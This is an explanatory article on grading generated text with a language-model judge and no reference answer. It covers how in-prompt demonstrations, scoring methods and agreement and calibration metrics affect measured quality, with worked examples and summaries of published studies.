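# Grading generated text with a language model and no reference answer: how the number of examples in the prompt affects agreement and calibration

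## How a language model grades text without a reference answer

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To grade text with one, someone puts a summary or an answer, usually written by another model, into a prompt that asks for a score, and takes what the LLM writes next as the grade. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" and the grading model the judge. They use the method to compare models, filter training data and pick the best of several candidate answers.

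Some judges work with a reference answer, a text that people accept as correct for the item being graded. A reference-free judge has none, though its prompt may still include the question or a source document. The prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are other items with their grades attached. The number of demonstrations is the shot count, or k, and a judge with none is zero-shot. Whether demonstrations improve a judge's grading depends on what they change, and their effect is easy to misread because many parts of the set-up can vary.

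### From word overlap to judges

Before language models were used as judges, the standard automatic metrics were ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translation. Both measure how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. They take little compute and give the same score every time, but they are often badly wrong when a text has many good versions. If the reference is "The council closed the pool for repairs", the sentence "Swimmers must wait while workers fix the baths" scores low because it shares almost no words with it, even though it carries much the same news. The false sentence "The council closed the school for repairs" scores high because only one word differs from the reference.

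References also take work, since people have to write and check them. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out that many tasks need several references per item, because the same information can be worded equally well in many ways. A metric with few or poor references does not evaluate properly, according to the paper. References are even harder to use for chat. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that most of its open-ended questions had no reference answer, and describes ROUGE and BLEU as ineffective for them.

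*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of systems that ROUGE scored higher. Crowd workers compared three summaries of each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles, including one that GPT-3 wrote from only a short instruction. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best or tied for best on 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, while the runners-up got 36% and 30%. But on a standard CNN test set, GPT-3 scored 24.7 on one version of ROUGE, against 31.4 for BRIO, a system trained on news summaries. The votes and the ROUGE scores come from different articles, but the gap is large and recurs across datasets. Several older reference-free metrics also failed to reproduce the human ranking, so removing the reference was not enough to make a metric agree with people.

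*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score summaries from the SummEval collection, giving it the source article but no reference summary. Its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order. ROUGE's correlation was between 0.165 and 0.205, depending on the version. UniEval, a much smaller model trained specifically for evaluation, reached 0.474, so beating ROUGE did not require a large general-purpose model. The bigger advantage of prompting a large model is probably convenience, because it can be set to grade a different quality by rewriting a sentence of the prompt.

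Judges have not fully replaced the old metrics. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when judges were more common than human evaluation. About 95% of papers still reported automatic metrics, with ROUGE and BLEU prominent among them. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared a judge with human graders.

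### What goes into the prompt

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here x is the item to grade, C is everything else in the prompt, ⊕ is the operation that combines them, and E is the evaluation the model generates from the result. Once the model is fixed, a researcher can adjust little besides C. C normally states the task, the criterion, the scale and the output format, and it may also include demonstrations.

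Here is an invented example, zero-shot and reference-free:

A language model can grade a summary of a news article for consistency, which means that the article must support everything in the summary. The prompt defines a scale from 1 (mostly unsupported) to 5 (fully supported) and includes an instruction to write only one whole number.

Article: The town council voted 6 to 3 on Monday to close
the Mill Lane pool for repairs. It will reopen in May.
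Summary: The council voted unanimously to close the Mill
Lane pool until May.
Score:
```

The two-shot version keeps every line and inserts two graded items before the one that needs a grade:

```
[Task, criterion, scale and output as above]

Article: A fire damaged two shops on Harbour Street on
Friday night. Firefighters reported no injuries.
Summary: A fire damaged two shops on Harbour Street.
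Score: 5

Article: From June the museum will charge adults £4.
Children will still enter free.
Summary: The museum will charge all visitors £4 from June.
Score: 2

Article: The town council voted 6 to 3 on Monday to close
the Mill Lane pool for repairs. It will reopen in May.
Summary: The council voted unanimously to close the Mill
Lane pool until May.
Score:
```

Real prompts are often longer. To grade coherence, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of it, a scale from 1 to 5, and a list of evaluation steps that the model had generated from the task and the criterion. The prompt ended with the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score. Removing the generated steps lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.514 to 0.500.

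A script has to find the grade in whatever the judge writes. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1", which express the same verdict, though a simple matching rule may miss one of them. To make the format more consistent, the prompt can dictate the wording of the last sentence or include a few demonstrations. Constrained decoding blocks any output that would break the format, but it may distort the model's own probabilities.

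### Scoring one text or comparing two

The pool prompt uses direct scoring, where the judge grades one text on its own. A pass/fail verdict on a single text is also direct scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts in the prompt and can sometimes declare a tie.

Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing texts in pairs and scoring each one directly. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Direct scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the two texts.

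Whether a model picks the better text more reliably by comparing two texts or by scoring each separately seems to depend on the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested several models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy when it compared the two responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3% against at best 74.2% with direct comparison. Their explanation is that a comparison puts more into the context, and a model must be stronger to use it.

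The format also determines what a demonstration contains, which for a pairwise judge is a question, two answers and a verdict. Zheng and colleagues built three demonstrations, one in which answer A was better, one in which B was better and one tie. GPT-4 generated the verdicts, so the demonstrations reflected a model's judgement rather than a person's.

### Reading the grade from text or from probabilities

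The obvious way to get a number from a judge is to read the one it writes. The other way uses the probabilities behind the writing. Before the model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), including each number on the scale. Weighting each score by its probability gives an average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

where s₁ to sₙ are the allowed scores and p(sᵢ) is the probability of each.

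*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking only a judge's most likely score discards the shape of its probability distribution over scores, so quite different assessments end up as the same number. Suppose a judge gives one summary a 45% probability of a 4, 40% of a 3, 10% of a 2 and 5% of a 5, and gives another a 90% probability of a 4 and 10% of a 5. Both summaries receive a 4, although their probability-weighted averages are 3.45 and 4.1.

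G-EVAL averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Liu and colleagues chose this method because the models often wrote the same score, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4 did not provide its probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 20 answers per summary. Averaging raised agreement with human ratings modestly for GPT-4, from 0.502 to 0.514, and more for GPT-3.5, from 0.346 to 0.401.

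Later comparisons mostly favour the average as well. Wang and colleagues found it more accurate than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 cases. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) got the same result in most of their usable runs with small open models. However, many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it scores, which narrowed the distribution a lot in the tests by Wang and colleagues. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the mean standard deviation of GPT-4o's direct scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once the model has written an explanation, its score is largely determined, so taking the average adds little.

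A yes/no verdict works the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of the tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no tokens together, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This number may not be a reliable measure of confidence. It is also not always available, because it requires a service that returns token probabilities, and some commercial services return them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

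Adding examples to the prompt might move a judge's average score from 3.2 to 3.4 while the written score stays at 3. A researcher who reads only the text would report no effect.

### A reference, a demonstration and a rubric

People often run these three together, perhaps because all of them give the judge something to go by. A rubric is a description of what each score means. The pool example shows how it differs from the other two, and from the source article:

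| Part of the prompt | What it is | In the pool example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A text that people accept as correct for this item | "The council voted 6 to 3 to close the pool for repairs until May." |
| Demonstration | A different item with its grade | The museum article and summary, with a score of 2 |
| Rubric | A description of each score | "3: one detail contradicts the article" |
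| Source document | The material that the graded text is about | The article on the council vote |

A judge with twenty demonstrations can still be reference-free, because the demonstrations don't contain the right answer to the item being graded. A zero-shot judge can also be given a reference. In summarization, the source article doesn't count as a reference, because it contains the facts but doesn't show what a good summary of them would be.

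Giving the judge a reference answer makes a large practical difference, and much of its job becomes comparison. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. In one case they show, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references particularly for factual tasks where the judge may not know the answer. Demonstrations might add little once the prompt contains the answer, so results from a judge with a reference can't be assumed to apply to one without.

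Published set-ups differ in what they give the judge. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gets a reference solution and a rubric with ten dimensions. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on second-language teaching, compares judge prompts with and without a reference, and with and without extra scaffolding, in a two-by-two design. This isolates the effect of the reference, but the scaffolding combines demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning, so their effects cannot be separated.

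*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) has a similar problem. Its shortest prompt contains a minimal instruction. The middle one adds fuller instructions and three or four examples, and the longest adds scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. The accuracy judge also had the verified answer throughout. The study is useful for understanding the effect of prompt detail, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the number of examples.

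A rubric may influence the judge's verdict as well as explain the scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined rubric text in isolation and found that it can contain signal that predicts the verdict. If a description of the grades can influence the verdict before the judge reads any answer, graded examples plausibly can too.

### What a demonstration could teach

A judge can adapt to demonstrations in its prompt without being retrained, which is called in-context learning. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, while demonstrations change only the input. Each prediction depends on all the text before it, so two graded summaries ahead of a third alter the probabilities of the third one's score. They have no effect on later prompts that omit them. Fine-tuning a judge on thousands of graded items instead changes its weights permanently.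 Gu and colleagues report that fine-tuned judges often do well on their makers' own tests but generalise poorly beyond them. In-context learning needs far fewer examples, but the model has to process them again for every item. The three-demonstration prompt that Zheng and colleagues tried made each call four times as expensive.

"Learning" may also be a generous word for it. The two demonstrations in the pool prompt could convey at least four things, and only some of them have to do with judging well:

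- The output format. Both examples end in a bare digit, so the judge becomes more likely to write "3" than "I would give this a 3 out of 5".
- The use of the scale. The museum summary contains one error and gets a 2. A judge inclined to give a 4 for a single slip now has evidence that the graders here are stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose their rating examples partly for this purpose, picking sentences on which people largely agreed and whose average rating lay close to a fixed point on the scale.
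- The frequency of each grade. Eight 5s and two 2s would suggest that most summaries are good, whatever the one at hand is like.
- The meaning of the criterion. The museum summary invents no event. It stretches a charge for adults to cover all visitors, and the low score shows that this counts as inconsistency.

Each of these lessons would affect the results differently. Learning the format means fewer answers that a script cannot read. Learning the scale or the frequency of grades could raise or lower every score without changing the summaries' ranking, and a rank correlation like Spearman's would not detect that shift. Understanding the criterion better should change which summaries rank higher. Going from zero demonstrations to two supplies all four lessons at once, so a change in the judge's scores alone does not show which one the judge learned.

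## How agreement and calibration are measured, and how they differ

Because a rank correlation misses a uniform shift in scores, demonstrations can seem to help or to do harm depending on which statistic a study reports. In this invented example, people have scored eight texts from 1 to 5, and a judge scores the same texts twice, once zero-shot and once with demonstrations in its prompt:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
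|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge, zero-shot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge, with demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The zero-shot judge adds a point to every score. With demonstrations, it matches the human score on five of the eight texts, but it now ranks text 6 above text 8, which people ranked the other way round. The usual measures give this picture:

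| Measure | Zero-shot | With demonstrations | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 62.5% | Lucky matches, and the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | -0.23 | 0.50 | The size of a miss |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical scores) | 0.69 | 0.84 | Whether the judge is too high or too low |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.85 | Differences in level and spread |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.86 | Everything except order |
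| Mean signed error | +1 | +0.125 | Order, and misses that cancel out |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0.375 | Order, and the direction of a miss |

The demonstrations improve five of these numbers and worsen both correlations. A paper that reported only Spearman would conclude that they did harm.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, also called exact match, is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same grade. If the human gives a 5, a 4 from the judge counts as just as wrong as a 1. Percent agreement can also be high by chance. If people pass 90% of texts, a judge that passes everything without reading agrees with them 90% of the time.

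Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c h_c\, j_c$$

Here p_o, the observed agreement, is the share of texts on which the two grades match, and p_e is the share that would match by luck alone. The value of p_e is the share of texts the human gives grade c times the share the judge gives grade c, summed over all grades. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.9.

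In the eight-text example, people give each score from 1 to 4 a quarter of the time, and the zero-shot judge gives each score from 2 to 5 equally often. They share three scores, so p_e is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. None of the judge's scores match, so kappa is -0.1875 / 0.8125, or -0.23. With demonstrations, p_e is 0.25 and kappa is (0.625 - 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.50.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one grade is rare. In an example from Artstein (2012), two people agree on 99% of items, but kappa is about -0.005 because each uses the rare label on 0.5% of the items and never on the same ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because an uneven mix of labels can lower both coefficients even when judges usually agree. Neither raw agreement nor kappa is misleading in general, but a kappa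 near zero is the more useful warning when a judge's job is to catch a few bad texts among many good ones.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it suits a rating scale better than plain kappa. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted coefficients fit many labelling tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

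The gap between agreement and kappa can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with human verdicts. Exact match exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an exact match of 84.9%. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. At the paper's chance level of about one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The exact-match figure leaves out items that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so ties probably account for much of the rest.

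Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores from one judge and one human, D_o is the average squared difference between their two scores for the same text. D_e is the average squared difference between all pairs of scores, pooled across both raters and all texts. The zero-shot judge is always one point off, so D_o is 1, and D_e is 3.2, which makes alpha 0.69. With demonstrations, D_o falls to 0.375 and D_e to 2.39, and alpha rises to 0.84.

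Alpha needs a rule for how far apart two grades are, and its value depends heavily on that rule. If the same scores are treated as unordered categories, alpha is -0.20 for the zero-shot judge and 0.53 with demonstrations. These values are close to kappa but not equal to it, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two measures as equivalent for two raters and unordered labels. They differ slightly because alpha pools both raters' scores to estimate chance agreement, as the worked examples in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) show, while kappa keeps them separate. Alpha also handles missing scores and any number of raters.

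Researchers developed these coefficients to measure agreement between people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that alpha treats raters as interchangeable and that chance correction is meant for random errors. A model judge's errors tend to be systematic, and no chance correction removes systematic errors.

### Correlation and error

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

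$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(j_i - \bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \,\sum_i (j_i - \bar j)^2}}$$

where h and j are the human's and the judge's scores and the bars mark their averages. Adding a constant to every score, or stretching the scale, leaves r unchanged. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, with tied texts sharing their average rank. It ignores the distances between scores too.

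Ties are a problem on a short scale, because when a hundred texts can receive only five possible scores, many must share a rank. The way repeated ratings are combined can change the measured correlation considerably. Elangovan and colleagues measured Claude 3 Sonnet's correlation with people on one subset of summaries and got 0.49 when they compared median ratings and 0.60 when they compared means.

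The two error measures keep the original units:

$$\text{ME} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (j_i - h_i), \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |j_i - h_i|$$

Mean signed error (ME) shows whether a judge is lenient or harsh on average. A judge that scores half the texts two points too high and the rest two points too low has an ME of zero. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is two, but MAE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low.

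Neither shows whether the judge can tell good texts from bad. Suppose a judge gives all eight texts a 3. Its MAE is 1, the same as the zero-shot judge's, and its percent agreement (25%) and kappa (0) are both better. Yet subtracting one point from each of the zero-shot judge's scores would make them all match the human grades, though real offsets are rarely so uniform. Anyone with a few human grades to estimate that offset might prefer the zero-shot judge to the one with demonstrations, because no simple adjustment would fix the latter's ranking errors.

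Correlation and agreement also differ for real judges. Elangovan and colleagues compared G-EVAL's reference-free relevance scores for SummEval summaries with the median of three human ratings. Spearman correlation was 0.53, which many papers would call moderate, but alpha was 0.25, which is low enough to reject the scores. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 judges graded answers against a reference answer. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by kappa.

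The right measure depends on how the scores are used. When they are used to rank systems, their order matters most. When there is a pass mark, their level matters too, because raising every score by one point can turn fails into passes. *BenGER*, whose judge sees a reference solution, reports correlations, MAE and kappa at the pass mark because its scores are used for both ranking and pass/fail decisions.

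### Two meanings of calibration

Score calibration means that the judge's scores have the same level and spread as human scores. ME measures the level, and comparing standard deviations measures the spread. In the eight-text example, the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.12. The zero-shot judge's scores have the same spread, but their level is wrong. With demonstrations, the level is nearly right and the spread is slightly narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.99.

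A judge can have a respectable agreement coefficient even when its scores fall in a narrow range. When Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large grade the coherence of summaries, its alpha with the human median was 0.49. Yet it never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, while the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. James describes the concordance correlation coefficient, which lowers Pearson's r when two sets of scores differ in level or spread. In the eight-text example, it is 0.71 for the zero-shot judge and 0.83 with demonstrations.

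Confidence calibration concerns something else: whether the judge's stated or computed probability of being right matches how often it is right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into B groups, or bins, by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

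where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Take 100 pass/fail verdicts in two bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.11. The judge is overconfident in both bins, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 30 of the 40 less confident verdicts had been right, their accuracy would have been 0.75 and the ECE would still be 0.11, but the judge would be underconfident in that bin. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for choosing which verdicts to check. This judge is right 74 times in 100, so it could get an ECE of zero by reporting 0.74 for every verdict.

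A judge can be well calibrated in one sense and poorly calibrated in the other. Suppose it passes 100 texts with 60% confidence each, and people pass 60 of them. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it is far too lenient because it passes all 40 texts that people reject. Examples in the prompt that made it stricter could correct the leniency but make its confidence less accurate, or the reverse.

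Studies report confidence calibration less often than agreement, partly because measuring it requires the judge's confidence in each grade as well as the grade itself. Norman and colleagues left it out because most of the providers they used don't expose token probabilities. A judge can instead write its confidence as a percentage, but that number may differ from the token probability.

### How human disagreement limits agreement

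Under all these measures, a grade is correct if it matches human grades, and people often disagree. Suppose 60% of people would pass a certain kind of text and 40% would fail it. Two people picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always passes such texts would agree with a random person 60% of the time, and no judge can do better, because nothing in the text predicts which person will grade it.

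Agreement between people isn't a strict ceiling for a judge. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this in simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random using the same underlying probabilities, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model's agreement was higher because comparing it with an annotator involves one annotator's noise instead of two.

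Averaging several people's scores reduces the noise and raises the limit. If raters' errors are independent, the highest Pearson correlation that a perfect judge can expect with their average is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{noise}}/m}}$$

where V_true is the variance of the scores that an endless supply of similar raters would average out to, V_noise is the variance of one rater's errors, and m is the number of raters per text. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a limit of this form. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one rater, 0.87 with three and 0.91 with five.

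Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, extends the estimate to datasets whose items differ in how many ratings they have or how much their raters disagree. The square of the limit should equal the correlation between two similar panels, so Cumlin checked it by splitting the raters of four datasets in half. The predicted and observed correlations were close in three datasets, such as 0.798 and 0.801 for speech clips. In the fourth, they were 0.258 and 0.297. The datasets covered speech, films and music, so the check tested the formula, not a judge of text.

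Disagreement among human labelers can also make a weak judge look good. Elangovan and colleagues examined a task with five human labels per item, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, the labelers' alpha with each other was 0.70 and the judge's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, so the judge seemed as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge's alpha was only 0.83, and it got 11% of those items wrong. The error rate is more informative here than a comparison of alphas, because selecting items with full agreement guarantees the labelers an alpha of 1.00. Reporting contested and uncontested items separately makes such errors visible.

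### Agreement with which people?

The formula for the limit assumes that every panel's ratings reflect the same opinion, plus noise. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models score each summary, giving them the source article and a description of the criterion but no reference summary, and used the probability-weighted average as the score. Averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the largest model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

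As the judge model grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. A weak judge doesn't explain this gap, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Random crowd ratings don't explain it either, since one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The average crowd rating for coherence had a reliability of 0.83, against 0.79 for the experts, so correcting for noise wouldn't reveal a problem with either panel.

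The expert and crowd panels seem to have responded to different things. The choice of system, out of 16, explained 18% to 34% of the variance in expert scores but only about 1% in crowd scores, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings varied with the source article instead. They are therefore nearly useless for ranking summarization systems, however consistent they are.

That doesn't prove the experts were right or that crowdworkers are poor graders. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and separately. The second round probably also made the experts' errors less independent, so the noise formula may overstate how reliable they were. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the split, and the study covers one dataset, one model family and one prompt template. The original SummEval researchers had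 already found almost no correlation between the panels, and Narayanan adds how this affects a judge's apparent quality.

Even within one panel, measured agreement depends on how the experts' opinions are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. If one panel grades the examples in the prompt and another grades the test items, a judge that follows the examples closely could agree less with the second panel as the number of examples rises.

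## Judging accuracy, informativeness and consistency without a reference

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on the quality it is grading, because each quality calls for different information. Accuracy is whether a text is true, informativeness is whether it says enough of what matters, and consistency is whether it fits its source and doesn't contradict itself. A text can pass on one and fail on another. The invented article about the Mill Lane pool reported a 6 to 3 vote to close it for repairs until May. Suppose that the pool also opened in 1974, which the article doesn't mention:

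| Summary | Accurate | Informative | Consistent with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council voted unanimously to close the pool until May." | No | Yes | No |
| "On Monday the council met, and its members took a vote on a matter that they had to decide." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The council voted 6 to 3 to close the pool, which opened in 1974, until May." | Yes | Yes | No |

Papers define accuracy, informativeness and consistency differently. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) defines informativeness as how well a text captures the key ideas of its source. Its accuracy question, used for translations, also covers missing content, and its consistency question doesn't mention the source. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (Jain, Keshava and colleagues, 2023) uses "consistency" to mean factual correctness given the source. Its "relevance",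 which means capturing the important information, is close to informativeness in *GPTScore*. Two results for "consistency" may therefore measure different things.

### Accuracy and the fluent false answer

Finance professionals wrote the following question for a test of judges. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. What does the lease cost her in the accounts for 2023? For low-value items, the accounting standard allows a simplified treatment that spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months to December. An answer of $3,000, the amount she had paid by then, could read just as well. To reject it, a judge has to know the accounting rule and do the arithmetic, because the wrong answer includes neither.

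*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can grade responses to questions that they can't answer themselves. Six models answered 160 business and finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts used a reference solution to mark each response as correct or incorrect, and a single error made the whole response incorrect. Each response got three expert grades, and the study excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

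Five of the six models then graded the same responses as judges. Because the experts had also marked each judge's own answers, the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas with the experts when the judge graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
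|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, a judge's agreement with the experts was barely better than chance on questions it had answered incorrectly. With a reference, even the small Qwen model did better than GPT-4o did without one. The paper describes reference-free agreement on the other questions as high. That description fits these figures less well than it fits the paper's pairwise test, where four of the five judges reached 0.65 to 0.79.

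Questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder for other models too, which changes the mix of right and wrong responses and can lower kappa by itself. But the same judges graded the same responses far better with a reference, so the mix can't be the main cause.

A reference has to be correct to help. When the judges graded single responses with references they had written themselves, kappa was at most 0.23 on the questions they had got wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also compared several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with expert references that people had edited to contain an error. Wrong references also occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions,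 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had earlier reported that models could use a reference to grade answers accurately even when they had first answered the question wrongly themselves. The judges in both studies are now old, and newer models can answer many more such questions. However, people often want to evaluate the newest models on questions that are still hard for them, and a judge of similar ability is likely to get many of those wrong too.

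### Informativeness and the long, empty answer

An uninformative answer is hard to detect when it contains no errors. The second pool summary in the table above, for example, would pass any check for errors. A judge has to identify what is missing, which requires some estimate of what a good answer would include. Judges may rely on length instead, since longer answers usually do say more, and their preference for longer answers is a known bias.

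*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, tests its three judges by having them grade control answers alongside the essays for each case. One control is the reference solution, another is the reference solution to a different case, which is expert legal writing on the wrong problem, and a third just repeats the facts of the case. This third control can be long, true and fully supported by the case file while containing no legal analysis, so a judge that gives it a middling score is giving credit for something other than informativeness. The judges in *GPBam* see the reference solution, but the same controls would work for a judge without one and need no human grades.

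Without a reference, a judge is likely to score incomplete answers too generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that rated single responses and found that the scores clustered near the top of the scale. Its explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation. That seems especially plausible for informativeness, because a judge may notice a false statement in a response, but nothing in the response shows what was left out.

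A source document helps only partly, because it doesn't show which of its facts matter most. Someone still has to decide whether a summary of the pool article is good enough without the vote count. A reference summary settles this by including or omitting the count, but it may be too narrow a standard if another selection of facts would serve readers equally well.

### Consistency and the true but unsupported summary

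Consistency is the easiest of the three to check without a reference if the judge has the source, because the judge can then compare the generated text with the source in its prompt instead of relying on knowledge from training. Without the source, the judge can still check whether the text contradicts itself.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much seeing the source document helps a judge. In one test, three judges assessed claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that it flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document easily beat the best one without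 it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

In one of their examples, someone asks what it typically costs to build another storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that they weren't enough to work out a figure. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in any of three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. The answer sounds careful, and it would have been right if the passages had contained no prices.

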